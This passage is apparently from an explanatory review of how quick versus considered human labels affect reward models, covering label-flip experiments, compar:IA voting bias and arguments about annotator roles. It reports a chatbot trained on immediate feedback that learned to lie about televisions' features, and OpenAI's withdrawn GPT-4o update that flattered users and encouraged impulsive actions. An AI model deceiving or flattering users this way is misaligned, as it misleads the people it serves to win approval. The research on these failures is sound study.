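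Developers could also repair the defect and see whether new annotators then choose the left image. This works for counts, hands and missing objects. It doesn't work for a prompt like "a futuristic sculpture", which Wiles and colleagues give as an example of a subjective request, because two people can study the same sculpture carefully and still disagree about whether it looks futuristic.

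## Effects on reward models and deployed systems

Random mistakes by annotators weaken the preferences a reward model learns but don't change their order. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer can reverse that order, so they can matter more after training.

### Random flips

Suppose an annotator's considered judgement would favour answer A with probability P, but in haste the annotator records the opposite with probability e, whichever answer the judgement favours. A label for A comes either from a correctly recorded judgement for A or from a flipped judgement for B:

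P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

With P = 0.8 and e = 0.2, P′ = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68. The score gap that best fits the labels falls from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, but A still wins. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why:

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

When e is below 50%, both sides have the same sign, so the favourite doesn't change. At 50% the labels contain no information, and above 50% the order reverses.

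A flip rate of 20% is plausible, since it would produce the 68% self-consistency found in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

In the example, random flips still shrink A's lead over an even split from 0.30 to 0.18, so a developer needs about (0.30/0.18)² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels to detect it equally well. Flips also reduce the score gap more for strong preferences than for weak ones. If 99% of considered judgements favour A, the same 20% flip rate lowers that share to 79% and cuts the score gap from 4.60 to 1.35.

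Real flip rates vary from pair to pair. In the annotation model from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the chance of a correct label rises with the annotator's ability and with the difference in quality between the answers. In one special case, about 67.5% of labels are correct. Annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but the chance of a correct label never drops below one half, so the ranking of the answers is preserved here too.

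### Errors that favour one feature

Now suppose that hurried annotators sometimes switch from the shorter answer to the longer one because it looks more thorough, but never switch the other way. If they switch a fraction e of the judgements that would have favoured the shorter answer, its share falls from P to P′ = (1 − e)P, and the longer answer wins whenever P′ is below one half.

| Considered judgements for the shorter answer | After 20% random flips | After 20% of them switch to the longer answer |
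|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% | 48% |

The one-sided errors in the second row change only 12% of the labels (a fifth of 60%), while the random flips change 20%, yet only the one-sided errors reverse the result. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the reversal more likely. A majority of 101 votes would pick the longer answer about 66% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 votes would pick it about 90% of the time.

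The damage can also spread to pairs that annotators judged correctly. A reward model learns which features preferred answers tend to have, so it may give longer answers higher scores everywhere, and a chatbot trained on those scores will write longer answers. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models generalise beyond the labels on individual pairs. The models predicted similar score gaps for pairs where annotators disagreed and pairs where they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. If the models had matched the split of votes on each pair, the disputed pairs would have had much smaller gaps.

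### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Wu, who ran the swap experiment on whether annotators notice a changed choice, also tested how flipped labels affect reward models. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, swapped the winner and loser in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained two language models as reward models: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma, with 2 billion. Wu trained each model several times from different random starts and tested it on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

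The average score gap between winners and losers halved at a flip rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it gave the labelled winner the higher score, changed much less.

| Training labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

This is roughly what the formula for random flips predicts. When a preference is slight, the best-fitting gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, so it halves at 25% flips. When P is 0.95, it halves at about 15%. Gemma's gap shrank less than the formula predicts, perhaps because one pass through the data does not bring a model to the best-fitting gaps.

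A smaller gap is not necessarily harmful. If every score is halved, the answers keep the same ranking. Halving the scores does affect reinforcement learning, where developers usually subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts too far from its original behaviour. It has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so a developer can correct for it by halving the penalty.

But individual verdicts can change even when accuracy is stable. DeBERTa trained with 10% of the labels flipped picked a different winner than DeBERTa trained on clean labels on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between two models trained on clean labels too.

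Errors in the test labels also make the fall in accuracy look smaller. By the same formula as for flips, if a random fifth of the test labels are wrong, a measured drop of 4.5 points corresponds to a real drop of 4.5/0.6 = 7.5 points. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset were wrong to begin with, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. That estimate may be low. If both groups were aiming at the same right answers and made independent errors equally often, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%. But differences in taste could account for some of the disagreement.

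#### Flipping close pairs

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels again, this time selecting pairs by score gap. Flipping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model in the first case and 23% in the second.

Wu concludes that errors on close pairs are especially dangerous, since annotators are also least sure about these pairs. However, the experiment flipped every label in the chosen group, which is more like a shared bias that leads annotators to judge every close comparison wrongly. An annotator with no idea which answer is better would get about half of the close pairs wrong, which removes information but does not teach the model the reverse preference. The result is therefore a reason to worry about systematic errors on close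 pairs, and it probably overstates the harm from simple indecision.

The small effect of flipping labels on the clearest pairs is also surprising, because under the Bradley-Terry loss a wrong label changes the model most when the model scores the opposite answer much higher. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing more to what a reward model learns, but the experiment did not test this separately.

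#### Choosing among answers

To test whether flipped labels also worsen a chatbot's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer, and then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on clean labels. Answers selected using clean training labels scored 0.335 points higher than a random choice. With 50% of the labels flipped, the gain was effectively zero.

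The test used the clean model to score every model's choices, including its own. A lower score therefore shows that a damaged model chose differently from the clean one, but it doesn't show whether people would have liked its choices less. Wu also points out that every damaged model gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more to choose from, which could give developers a false sense of progress. This would happen with any scorer, even one that assigned random numbers, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four.

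Wu's claim that flipped labels make reward models rely on length needs qualifying. Wu reports in the main text that the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with 50% flipped, but the first number is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. In the appendix, the Pearson correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.22 at both 10% and 20% flips and to 0.29 at 30%, then falls to 0.15 at 50%.

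The length bias grew up to the 30% level on a consistent measure, but the jump to 0.39 compares two different measures. Wu attributes the low Pearson value at 50% to scores being compressed towards zero. Uniform compression cannot be the reason, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. Wu also describes the result as "scores ordered by length", but a Spearman correlation of 0.39 is much too weak for that.

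All of these flips were artificial. Wu did not ask annotators to judge the training pairs again, so the experiment shows how much random label error a reward model can tolerate, but not how much error first-pass labels contain. Both models were also small. Wu notes that commercial reward models typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more and might tolerate more errors, or make them harder to detect.

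### Feedback after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when the feedback was given, which is closer to the difference between a first-pass and a considered label. They trained chatbots to advise customers, mainly in an online shop. For example, a customer who wants an 8K television sees three sets but has to ask the chatbot about their features. The chatbot knows them and can tell the truth or lie.

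A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers in training. It compared two chatbot services immediately after deciding what to buy in one condition, and in the other only after it was told whether the purchase met its requirement. The training data included 10,000 comparisons for each type of advice.

A utility score measured how well customers did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 scores 0.8. The table gives the average score for Llama-2-7B, a small chatbot model.

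| Training method | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| DPO, without a reward model | −0.51 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. Customer satisfaction was nevertheless 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on later feedback said that none did.

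Immediate feedback rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's expectations, which it can easily do by lying. Once the customer knows the outcome, a lie about the product no longer improves the feedback. The simulated outcome needn't be very accurate, as long as the chatbot's sales talk can't influence it. When the researchers used the small chatbot model itself to simulate outcomes, utility under reinforcement learning was still 0.12.

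How long the customer has to wait depends on how quickly the consequences appear. Liang and colleagues assume that each step into the future counts for a fraction γ of the previous one, and that rewards at each step vary within a range R. If feedback comes after N steps, the consequences still to come can change a comparison by at most:

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this is 9 when N is 0 steps, 1.1 when N is 20 and 0.05 when N is 50. A television's resolution is obvious on the first day, but pension advice might take decades to judge.

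#### What people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues also had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, each trained with DPO on one of the two kinds of simulated feedback. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on later feedback |
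|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely distinguish the two chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. The second ratings, which are considered judgements by the same people, do distinguish them. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 shows how much an outcome can change people's opinion of an answer they liked.

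However, the training used no human ratings. The simulated customer may have been easier to deceive than a real one, or may have reacted differently to disappointment. The task also puts immediate feedback at a severe disadvantage, since customers could not check features such as a television's resolution themselves, and thinking longer would not have helped. The results support giving annotators information about consequences, but provide little evidence about whether to give them more time.

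### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

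A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and more cautious. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

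Some commentators were less cautious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically the thumbs ratings. It also says testers had been told to focus on tone and style, but OpenAI had said only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing.

OpenAI did not report training a version that left out only the thumbs data, so the size of that data's effect is unknown. We also do not know how many users would have changed their ratings later. A thumbs-up may be a quick reaction to praise, but a user can also click it after trying the advice.

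The case is better evidence about how companies check their models. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. But if users tend to reward flattery, such a test will favour a model trained to flatter them.

Some expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had spent much longer with the model than someone clicking a button, but their objection was still an intuition that they could not fully explain, so the episode was not simply a case of quick judgement prevailing over careful judgement.

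### Public votes and the way answers arrive

Public comparison sites collect many first-pass labels, which developers use to rank models and sometimes to train them. The French government site compar:IA provides a cleaner test of these labels than Surge AI's review of LMArena, because it showed identical answers in two ways.

From March 2026, the site saved some answers to reuse when another visitor asked the same model the same question. It chose at random whether to show a saved answer or a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, taking a median of 4.3 seconds, while saved ones appeared in full in about 0.3 seconds. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that showing a saved answer instead of a new one to the same prompt lowered the answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, ignoring ties.

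The researchers also found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. In the Bradley-Terry model, the change in delivery lowered the score gap by about 1.2, from log(0.57/0.43) = 0.28 to log(0.29/0.71) = −0.90. A shift of that size could reverse a three-to-one preference for an answer.

Visitors explained their votes as if the content had differed. When a text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Like the shoppers choosing stockings, they didn't mention something that had affected their choice.

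The comparison of identical texts was not randomised, but its result agrees closely with that of the random draw. Many of the repeated prompts were short, and the most common one accounted for 19% of the answers in the draw, so the effect might be different in ordinary conversations. Most chatbots also show all their answers gradually. The bias would matter most if one model's answers came from storage more often than another's. Developers who use the site's data can avoid the bias, because the published records mark which answers came from storage.

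Among answers that appeared gradually, taking longer made no detectable difference to the vote, although the site's designers had expected people to prefer faster answers. Each doubling of the wait did make visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, but a vote between two slow answers cannot measure that effect.

Length was more clearly associated with winning. Chen and colleagues found that an answer about 2.7 times as long as usual won 13.9 points more often. Unlike the delivery result, this result does not isolate a bias, because longer answers may have contained more useful information.

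None of these visitors voted again on the same pair, so we don't know whether a second look would have removed the effect of delivery. It might well have if both answers were already on the screen, since visitors would no longer see the difference in how they arrived.

One proposed remedy is to train only on the votes of attentive users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) has users compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and estimates each user's attentiveness from their history of choices. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often than not, while inattentive users should choose each about equally. This filter could remove random clicking but not a bias that attentive users share. It could also exclude someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style.

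### No direct comparison yet

No one seems to have published the most direct test of whether considered labels make better reward models than first labels. The test would be to collect both labels from the same annotators on the same pairs, then train two otherwise identical reward models, one on each set.

The closest study is Blair, Larson and Law's *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They asked 21 people what counts as respectful behaviour in a game where characters pick apples from one another's orchards, and nine people how a self-driving car should act when it has to harm someone. Each participant first criticised a few examples. A chatbot then suggested features that seemed to matter to them and others they might consider, and the participant explained whether they agreed.

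A language model given the whole conversation, including the reflective dialogue, was 9–12% more accurate at predicting how the participant would judge new examples than one given only the participant's explained examples. This suggests that reflection can help a model predict someone's judgements, but it does not show that reflection improved those judgements. The dialogue gave the model more information about each participant, which could have helped even if nobody changed their mind. Participants also labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so their answers may have shifted towards the features it brought up. Blair and colleagues did not collect labels before the dialogue for comparison.

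Other projects have done parts of the necessary experiment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained reward models on judgements of the same pairs of paths under different instructions, but gave each set of instructions to different people. *ResponseRank* found that a reward model learned more from how many annotators agreed on a pair than from annotators' stated strength of preference. Both measures add information to a first label, but neither gives the annotator a chance to revise it.

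*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does have repeated labels from the same people, but only 75, and the researchers excluded them from training. They trained their reward model on 291 clear preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of choices correctly. People repeated only 74% of their clear preferences, so the formula for stable views implies that even a model that predicted those views perfectly would match about 85% of single labels.

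A matched experiment would need a test that does not favour either set of labels. Testing against first-pass or considered labels would favour the model trained on the same kind. Known facts or later outcomes would provide a fairer test where they exist.

The test would also have to be large. Randomly flipping 10% of labels in Wu's study changed accuracy by 0.9 points and the verdict on 11.3% of pairs. If revised labels had an effect of that size, the difference in accuracy between the two models would have a standard error of about 1.1 points on 1,000 test pairs, which is too large to detect a 0.9-point difference. On Wu's 8,552 pairs, it would be about 0.4 points. These estimates leave out the variation between training runs, so researchers would also need to train each model several times.

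## Arguments over which labels should train reward models

Nobody has directly compared reward models trained on quick judgements with ones trained on considered judgements, so developers have to choose partly by argument. An experiment could settle the arguments about how much accuracy a labelling budget can buy, but more data would not settle those about whose judgement a chatbot or image generator ought to follow.

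### The case for quick labels

Hardly anyone seems to defend quick labels as the ideal. The clearest case for them comes from Evans, a researcher who wants to move beyond them. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides for a 2017 talk, he notes that quick judgements are cheap to collect, suit standard machine-learning methods and correlate with slow judgements. A system trained to win quick approval might therefore also do well by slower standards at first, but he expects quick and slow judgements of it to diverge eventually.

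Quick and slow judgements may agree on most of what a chatbot writes today, but they could diverge as training changes the answers people judge. Training on quick judgements favours any answer that looks better at a glance than it is. The shopping chatbot in Liang and colleagues' study learned to lie about televisions in this way.

If annotators' errors are random, there is a strong argument for collecting many quick labels instead of fewer considered ones. Suppose quick labels are right 70% of the time and considered labels 80%, which is 20 and 30 percentage points better than a coin flip. The number of labels a developer needs is inversely proportional to the square of that margin, so one considered label is worth about (30/20)² = 2.25 quick ones. If a considered label costs more than about 2.25 times as much as a quick one, the developer should get a better reward model by spending the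 same money on quick labels.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made a related choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes their hope that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering. However, they were deciding how heavily to vet labels, not how long annotators should think.

Quick labels also resemble a user's first reading of an answer. For a joke, a birthday message or a picture for a slide, the first impression may be most of what matters. But people also act on answers, and someone who follows the advice about cake pans will care that batter spilled onto the oven floor, however good the answer looked. For advice, a label that takes the result into account is closer to the user's experience than one that only matches the user's reading speed.

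Another argument for quick labels is that they leave less room for rationalisation. In Wilson and Schooler's study, students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts. That is a good reason not to require written reasons on matters of taste, but it gives little reason to deny annotators more time or a calculator. Quick choices can also have causes that annotators don't notice, such as the way an answer appears on the screen.

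The risk of persuasion is harder to dismiss, because many ways of helping annotators think involve showing them an argument. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, propose a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They tried it informally with human experts, one of whom had to lie about a question in theoretical computer science. The non-expert judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. Letting the judge ask questions fixed the problem in a second debate.

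Irving and Askell suspect that debate makes people better judges if they are already good enough, by exposing their biases, and otherwise makes them worse, by giving them arguments that suit those biases. They call this only an intuition and do not know which side of the threshold most people are on. An annotator who decides alone in ten seconds cannot be misled by a debater, although the answers themselves may be persuasive.

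### The case for considered labels

Irving and Askell expect direct answers to reflect mostly fast, intuitive thinking, but they want AI systems to learn from a combination of fast and slow thinking. Their ideal is the answer a person would give after learning about their own biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They connect this to the philosophical idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person's general principles and judgements about particular cases fit together.

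Evans has a similar target, a system that takes whichever action people would approve of most after, say, five days of thought. He refers to Paul Christiano's work on "approval-directed agents". Such judgements are appealing because people would stand by them. If an annotator would disown a label after a minute's thought, a chatbot trained on it is learning something the annotator doesn't want.

The case for considered labels is hard to answer on checkable matters, because a quick label can be wrong. But annotators sometimes lack knowledge rather than time. Irving and Askell's examples of hard questions include whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes knowledge of medicine and law to answer. Another example is a game in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. The right amount may depend on local custom, so a developer would have to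 ask people who know it.

Annotators may also need to know what the AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car will drive almost perfectly after training. An annotator who wrongly assumes that it will could still choose the cliff road after long thought. In the paper's experiment, changing what people believed about the system's abilities changed their preferences.

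The main objection to this position is that considered labels cost more and may not be much better. In Evans and colleagues' main study, extra time produced only modest gains. This result weakens the case for making annotators wait, but not the case for giving them relevant facts they lack.

### Keeping both labels

A developer can also predict slow labels from quick ones, as Evans and colleagues tried to do. Evans illustrates this with an imaginary annotator, Alice, who gives, after different amounts of time, the probability that a claim is true.

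| Claim | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 320 seconds | 540 seconds | Long research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut the Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defence votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alice's first answer to the last claim is the same as her final one, so researching it would be a waste. Her early answers about Romney point in the right direction, but those about the Keynesian response are uninformative. With enough examples from Alice and other people, a model might learn which quick answers to trust.

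In a pilot with 500 questions for each of two tasks, Evans compared spending a budget mostly on the quickest judgements with spending the same amount on a mix of quick and slower ones. He concluded that paying for time to calculate or research helped the models. However, the models were predicting correct answers, not anyone's considered preferences.

This approach aims to predict the slow judgement, so it is a version of the case for considered labels that costs less to carry out. It also assumes that the relationship between quick and slow labels stays the same. If a chatbot learns to write answers that look right in a 20-second reading, a predictor trained on older answers will give too much weight to quick approval. The developer would have to keep buying slow labels for the newest outputs.

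Even without the predictor, keeping both labels also lets a developer find out later which questions made people change their minds, which is impossible if only the final label is stored.

### Is there a preference to learn from?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether a label reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They recommend a different treatment for each kind of response:

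- If annotators have no preference, exclude their answers or give them less weight.
- If annotators construct a preference on the spot, improve the question and interpret the answers with caution.
- If the task itself confuses people, repair it or screen the annotators.
- If the preference is genuine, train on it, and preserve differences between people.

This advice applies to both quick and considered labels. An annotator who has no preference cannot discover one by taking more time, but may invent one. An annotator choosing between two nearly identical greetings will probably not choose any better after ten minutes.

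One objection to asking annotators again is the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that repeating even a small set of items would help. In a project with 50,000 pairs, for example, repeating 500 would add 1% to the labelling cost and estimate how often annotators give the same answer twice to within about 4 percentage points, though it would not identify which of the other 49,500 labels to distrust.

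It is also unclear how much harm non-attitudes do. If nobody cares which greeting a chatbot uses, random labels about greetings may waste money without making the chatbot worse.

### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the goal. They point out that annotators usually judge how well a response meets a standard, such as following instructions or avoiding harm, and rarely say what they personally want. In their view, labels are evidence about these standards, and the standards should come from agreement among the people an AI system affects.

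One of their examples is a chatbot that could write copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy this, and could still say so after a week's thought, because they were asked only about their enjoyment. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot should write them has to ask a different question, and might give copyright holders a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward model can work well for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or helping with maths homework, where people can usually say how they would trade off their goals. For a general assistant, they propose the standard of a good assistant, which would, for instance, help someone understand a difficult personal choice without pretending to know which option is best.

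Somebody still has to decide whether a particular answer meets that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on human judgements of ideal assistance. Their argument is a good reason to change what annotators are asked, but it doesn't settle how long annotators should think, or whether developers should use their first judgement or a later one.

### What annotators are there to do

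Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In the second, evidence, they help the designers learn about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, they have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public. Coyne does not discuss how quickly annotators should work, but each role suggests a different answer.

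| Role | Coyne's example | What makes a label right | Label to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers would agree | The cheapest one that matches the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Is its judgement about a medication dose correct? | The facts | Considered, with sources and expertise |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | The community's view | First reaction or settled view, depending on which the developer needs to know |
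| Authority | Should it take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | A representative group decided it fairly | Whichever one the annotators regard as final |

Coyne classes the work of Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI mainly as extension, because they said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Annotators in that role copy the researchers' judgement, so they don't need to reconsider a quick label that already matches it. But the researchers' own quick and considered views may differ, and they would then have to decide which the annotators should copy.

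When labels are used as evidence about a community, the right kind depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer who wants to know whether people will wince at a word needs their quick judgement, because an hour's reflection could hide that reaction. Considered judgements are more useful for finding out which words people think a chatbot should avoid.

The question changes most when annotators have authority. In an election, a vote counts even if the voter decided in the queue. Annotators with this kind of authority should be able to reconsider, but the developer should not choose between their quick and considered answers because one is wiser. Coyne thinks a group of annotators could have such authority only if it is representative of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

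If a company asks only some annotators to reconsider, it can turn them from sources of evidence or authority into extensions of its own judgement. Suppose 60% of annotators agree with the company about a political question, and a quarter of people change their answer when asked to reconsider. If the company asks only those who disagree, support for its view rises to 70%. If it asks everyone, support falls to 55%. In the first case, the company could announce that 70% of the public agreed after careful thought, even though the increase came from its choice of whom to ask. Coyne similarly warns that developers can claim to defer to annotators while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for the results.

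One label can also cover several roles. An answer about a vaccine may need a factual check, a choice of tone and a decision about political neutrality. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities and treating each according to its role. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne acknowledges this difficulty but replies that a single overall label also weights the qualities, without making the weights explicit.

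### Does reflection have a stopping point?

Anyone who prefers considered labels has to say how much consideration is enough, because an annotator could always read another source or hear another argument. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an AI system that picks the action its operator would think good "upon reflection", and notes that a formal version would have to define that phrase.

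People can also reach different conclusions after careful reflection. *Building AIs that do human like philosophy* describes how philosophers adjust their intuitions and principles until the two fit, and notes that they may still endorse different results. Irving and Askell expect disagreements to remain even at reflective equilibrium, and say it is unclear whether that concept is well defined for real people.

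Suppose an annotator compares a gentle and a blunt reply to someone whose novel has been rejected. She may settle on the blunt reply if she first thinks about the years people lose to false encouragement, or on the gentle one if she first thinks about writers who gave up after one harsh comment. Either way she has thought carefully and made no factual mistake, so neither label has a better claim to be her considered judgement.

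Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related problem. People's preferences sometimes change without any learning or reasoning, by drift or because they decide to cultivate a new taste. In these cases, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one.

These objections are much weaker for questions of fact. The annotator can compare the two cake pans by calculating their areas or by pouring water from one into the other, and every sound method gives the same result. The developer can also see that checking a medication dose improves a label without knowing where perfect reflection would end.

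Quick labels also need a time limit, since annotators may judge an output differently after two seconds than after thirty. Defenders of quick labels can reply that users' reading times supply a natural limit. That limit suits a study of first impressions, but it is arbitrary for judging an output about a dose that the user will take tomorrow.

A developer could stop giving annotators more time once it changes few of their answers. Evans's pilot recorded how often people switched between thinking a political statement was probably true and thinking it was probably false.

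| Period | Answers that crossed 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 to 60 seconds | 12% |
| 60 to 180 seconds | 11% |
| 180 to 540 seconds | 5% |

The figures leave out people who moved away from exactly 50%, and many participants did not use all their time. Stable answers were not necessarily right. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds, although many answers were still wrong. Once improvement slows, waiting longer is no longer worth the money, at least without new information.

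Developers could test whether the order of arguments affects annotators' judgements by giving them the same arguments in random order. If 70% prefer the blunt reply when they first read about false encouragement, and 40% when they first read about harsh comments, the order accounts for the 30-point difference. Training on either figure as the considered view would be misleading. The developer could instead record the preference as unsettled, or let the chatbot ask users how blunt they want it to be.

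### A budget example

Suppose one considered label costs as much as nine quick ones, and a developer can afford either for each pair. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each quick label is right 70% of the time, and the annotators make their errors independently. The majority of nine is right if at least five are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9 − k), for k = 5 to 9, which is about 0.90

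C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine annotators are right. A considered label that is right 80% of the time would be poor value for money here.

Now suppose that a fifth of the pairs are misleading, like the pair about cake pans, and that quick labels are right only 30% of the time on those. The majority is then right on about 10% of the misleading pairs, and overall accuracy is:

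0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.74

If the considered label is still right 80% of the time on every pair, it now performs better. The two methods perform equally well when about one pair in eight is misleading.

More quick labels would not fix the bias, just as they would not fix hurried annotators' preference for longer answers. This holds whether the developer adds the labels to the same pairs or to new ones. The majority vote's accuracy can only approach 80%.

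The developer can do better by treating the two kinds of pair differently.

| Use of the same budget | Labels that are right |
|---|---|
| Nine quick labels on every pair | 74% |
| One considered label on every pair | 80% |
| Considered labels on the misleading fifth, nine quick labels on the rest | 88% |
| Considered labels on two-fifths of pairs, including all the misleading ones | 86% |

The last row matters most in practice, since nobody can identify misleading pairs perfectly. The developer might send every pair with a checkable claim for careful labelling, and would benefit substantially even if half of those pairs turned out to be ordinary.

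The result depends on considered labels being more accurate than quick ones on misleading pairs. If careful annotators fall for the same fluent errors and label only 30% of those pairs correctly, the developer gains much less by sending the pairs to them.

### When to ask again

A simple rule follows from the example. Let q be the chance that the label the developer already has is right, c the chance that a considered label would be right, L the cost of training on a wrong label and k the cost of asking again. If the considered label would replace the existing one, asking again pays when:

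(c − q) × L > k

Suppose a considered label costs $4.50.

| Pair | q | c | Ask if a wrong label costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading, with nine quick votes | 10% | 80% | about $6.40 |
| Ordinary, with a 5–4 vote | 70% | 80% | $45 |
| Ordinary, with a 6–3 vote | 93% | 80% | Never worth asking |

Checkable facts are good candidates because looking them up raises c. If an answer states a medication dose, someone should look it up, even if all the quick labels agree.

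Close calls have a low q, but c may be low too. If annotators are split because one answer contains an error that half of them missed, a second look can help. If they are split because some prefer a plain style and others an ornate one, pressing them for a verdict would only hide the disagreement. A wrong label also does little harm when the two answers are almost equally good.

Annotators can use the same pairwise comparison to judge a joke or a drug dose, but a wrong dose can put someone in hospital. Irving and Askell suggest that when a decision might be catastrophic, people can delay it and gather more data. A developer could likewise leave a pair out of training until someone qualified has checked it.

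Checking only the pairs that annotators disagree on would miss many misleading pairs, because annotators often agree on those too. In the budget example, a unanimous vote of nine would be right only about 80% of the time. A developer should therefore send some unanimous pairs for considered labels as well. If no pairs were misleading, considered labels would contradict unanimous votes about 20% of the time because of their own errors. If a fifth of pairs were misleading, the rate would be 32%. A random sample of 200 unanimous pairs would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases.
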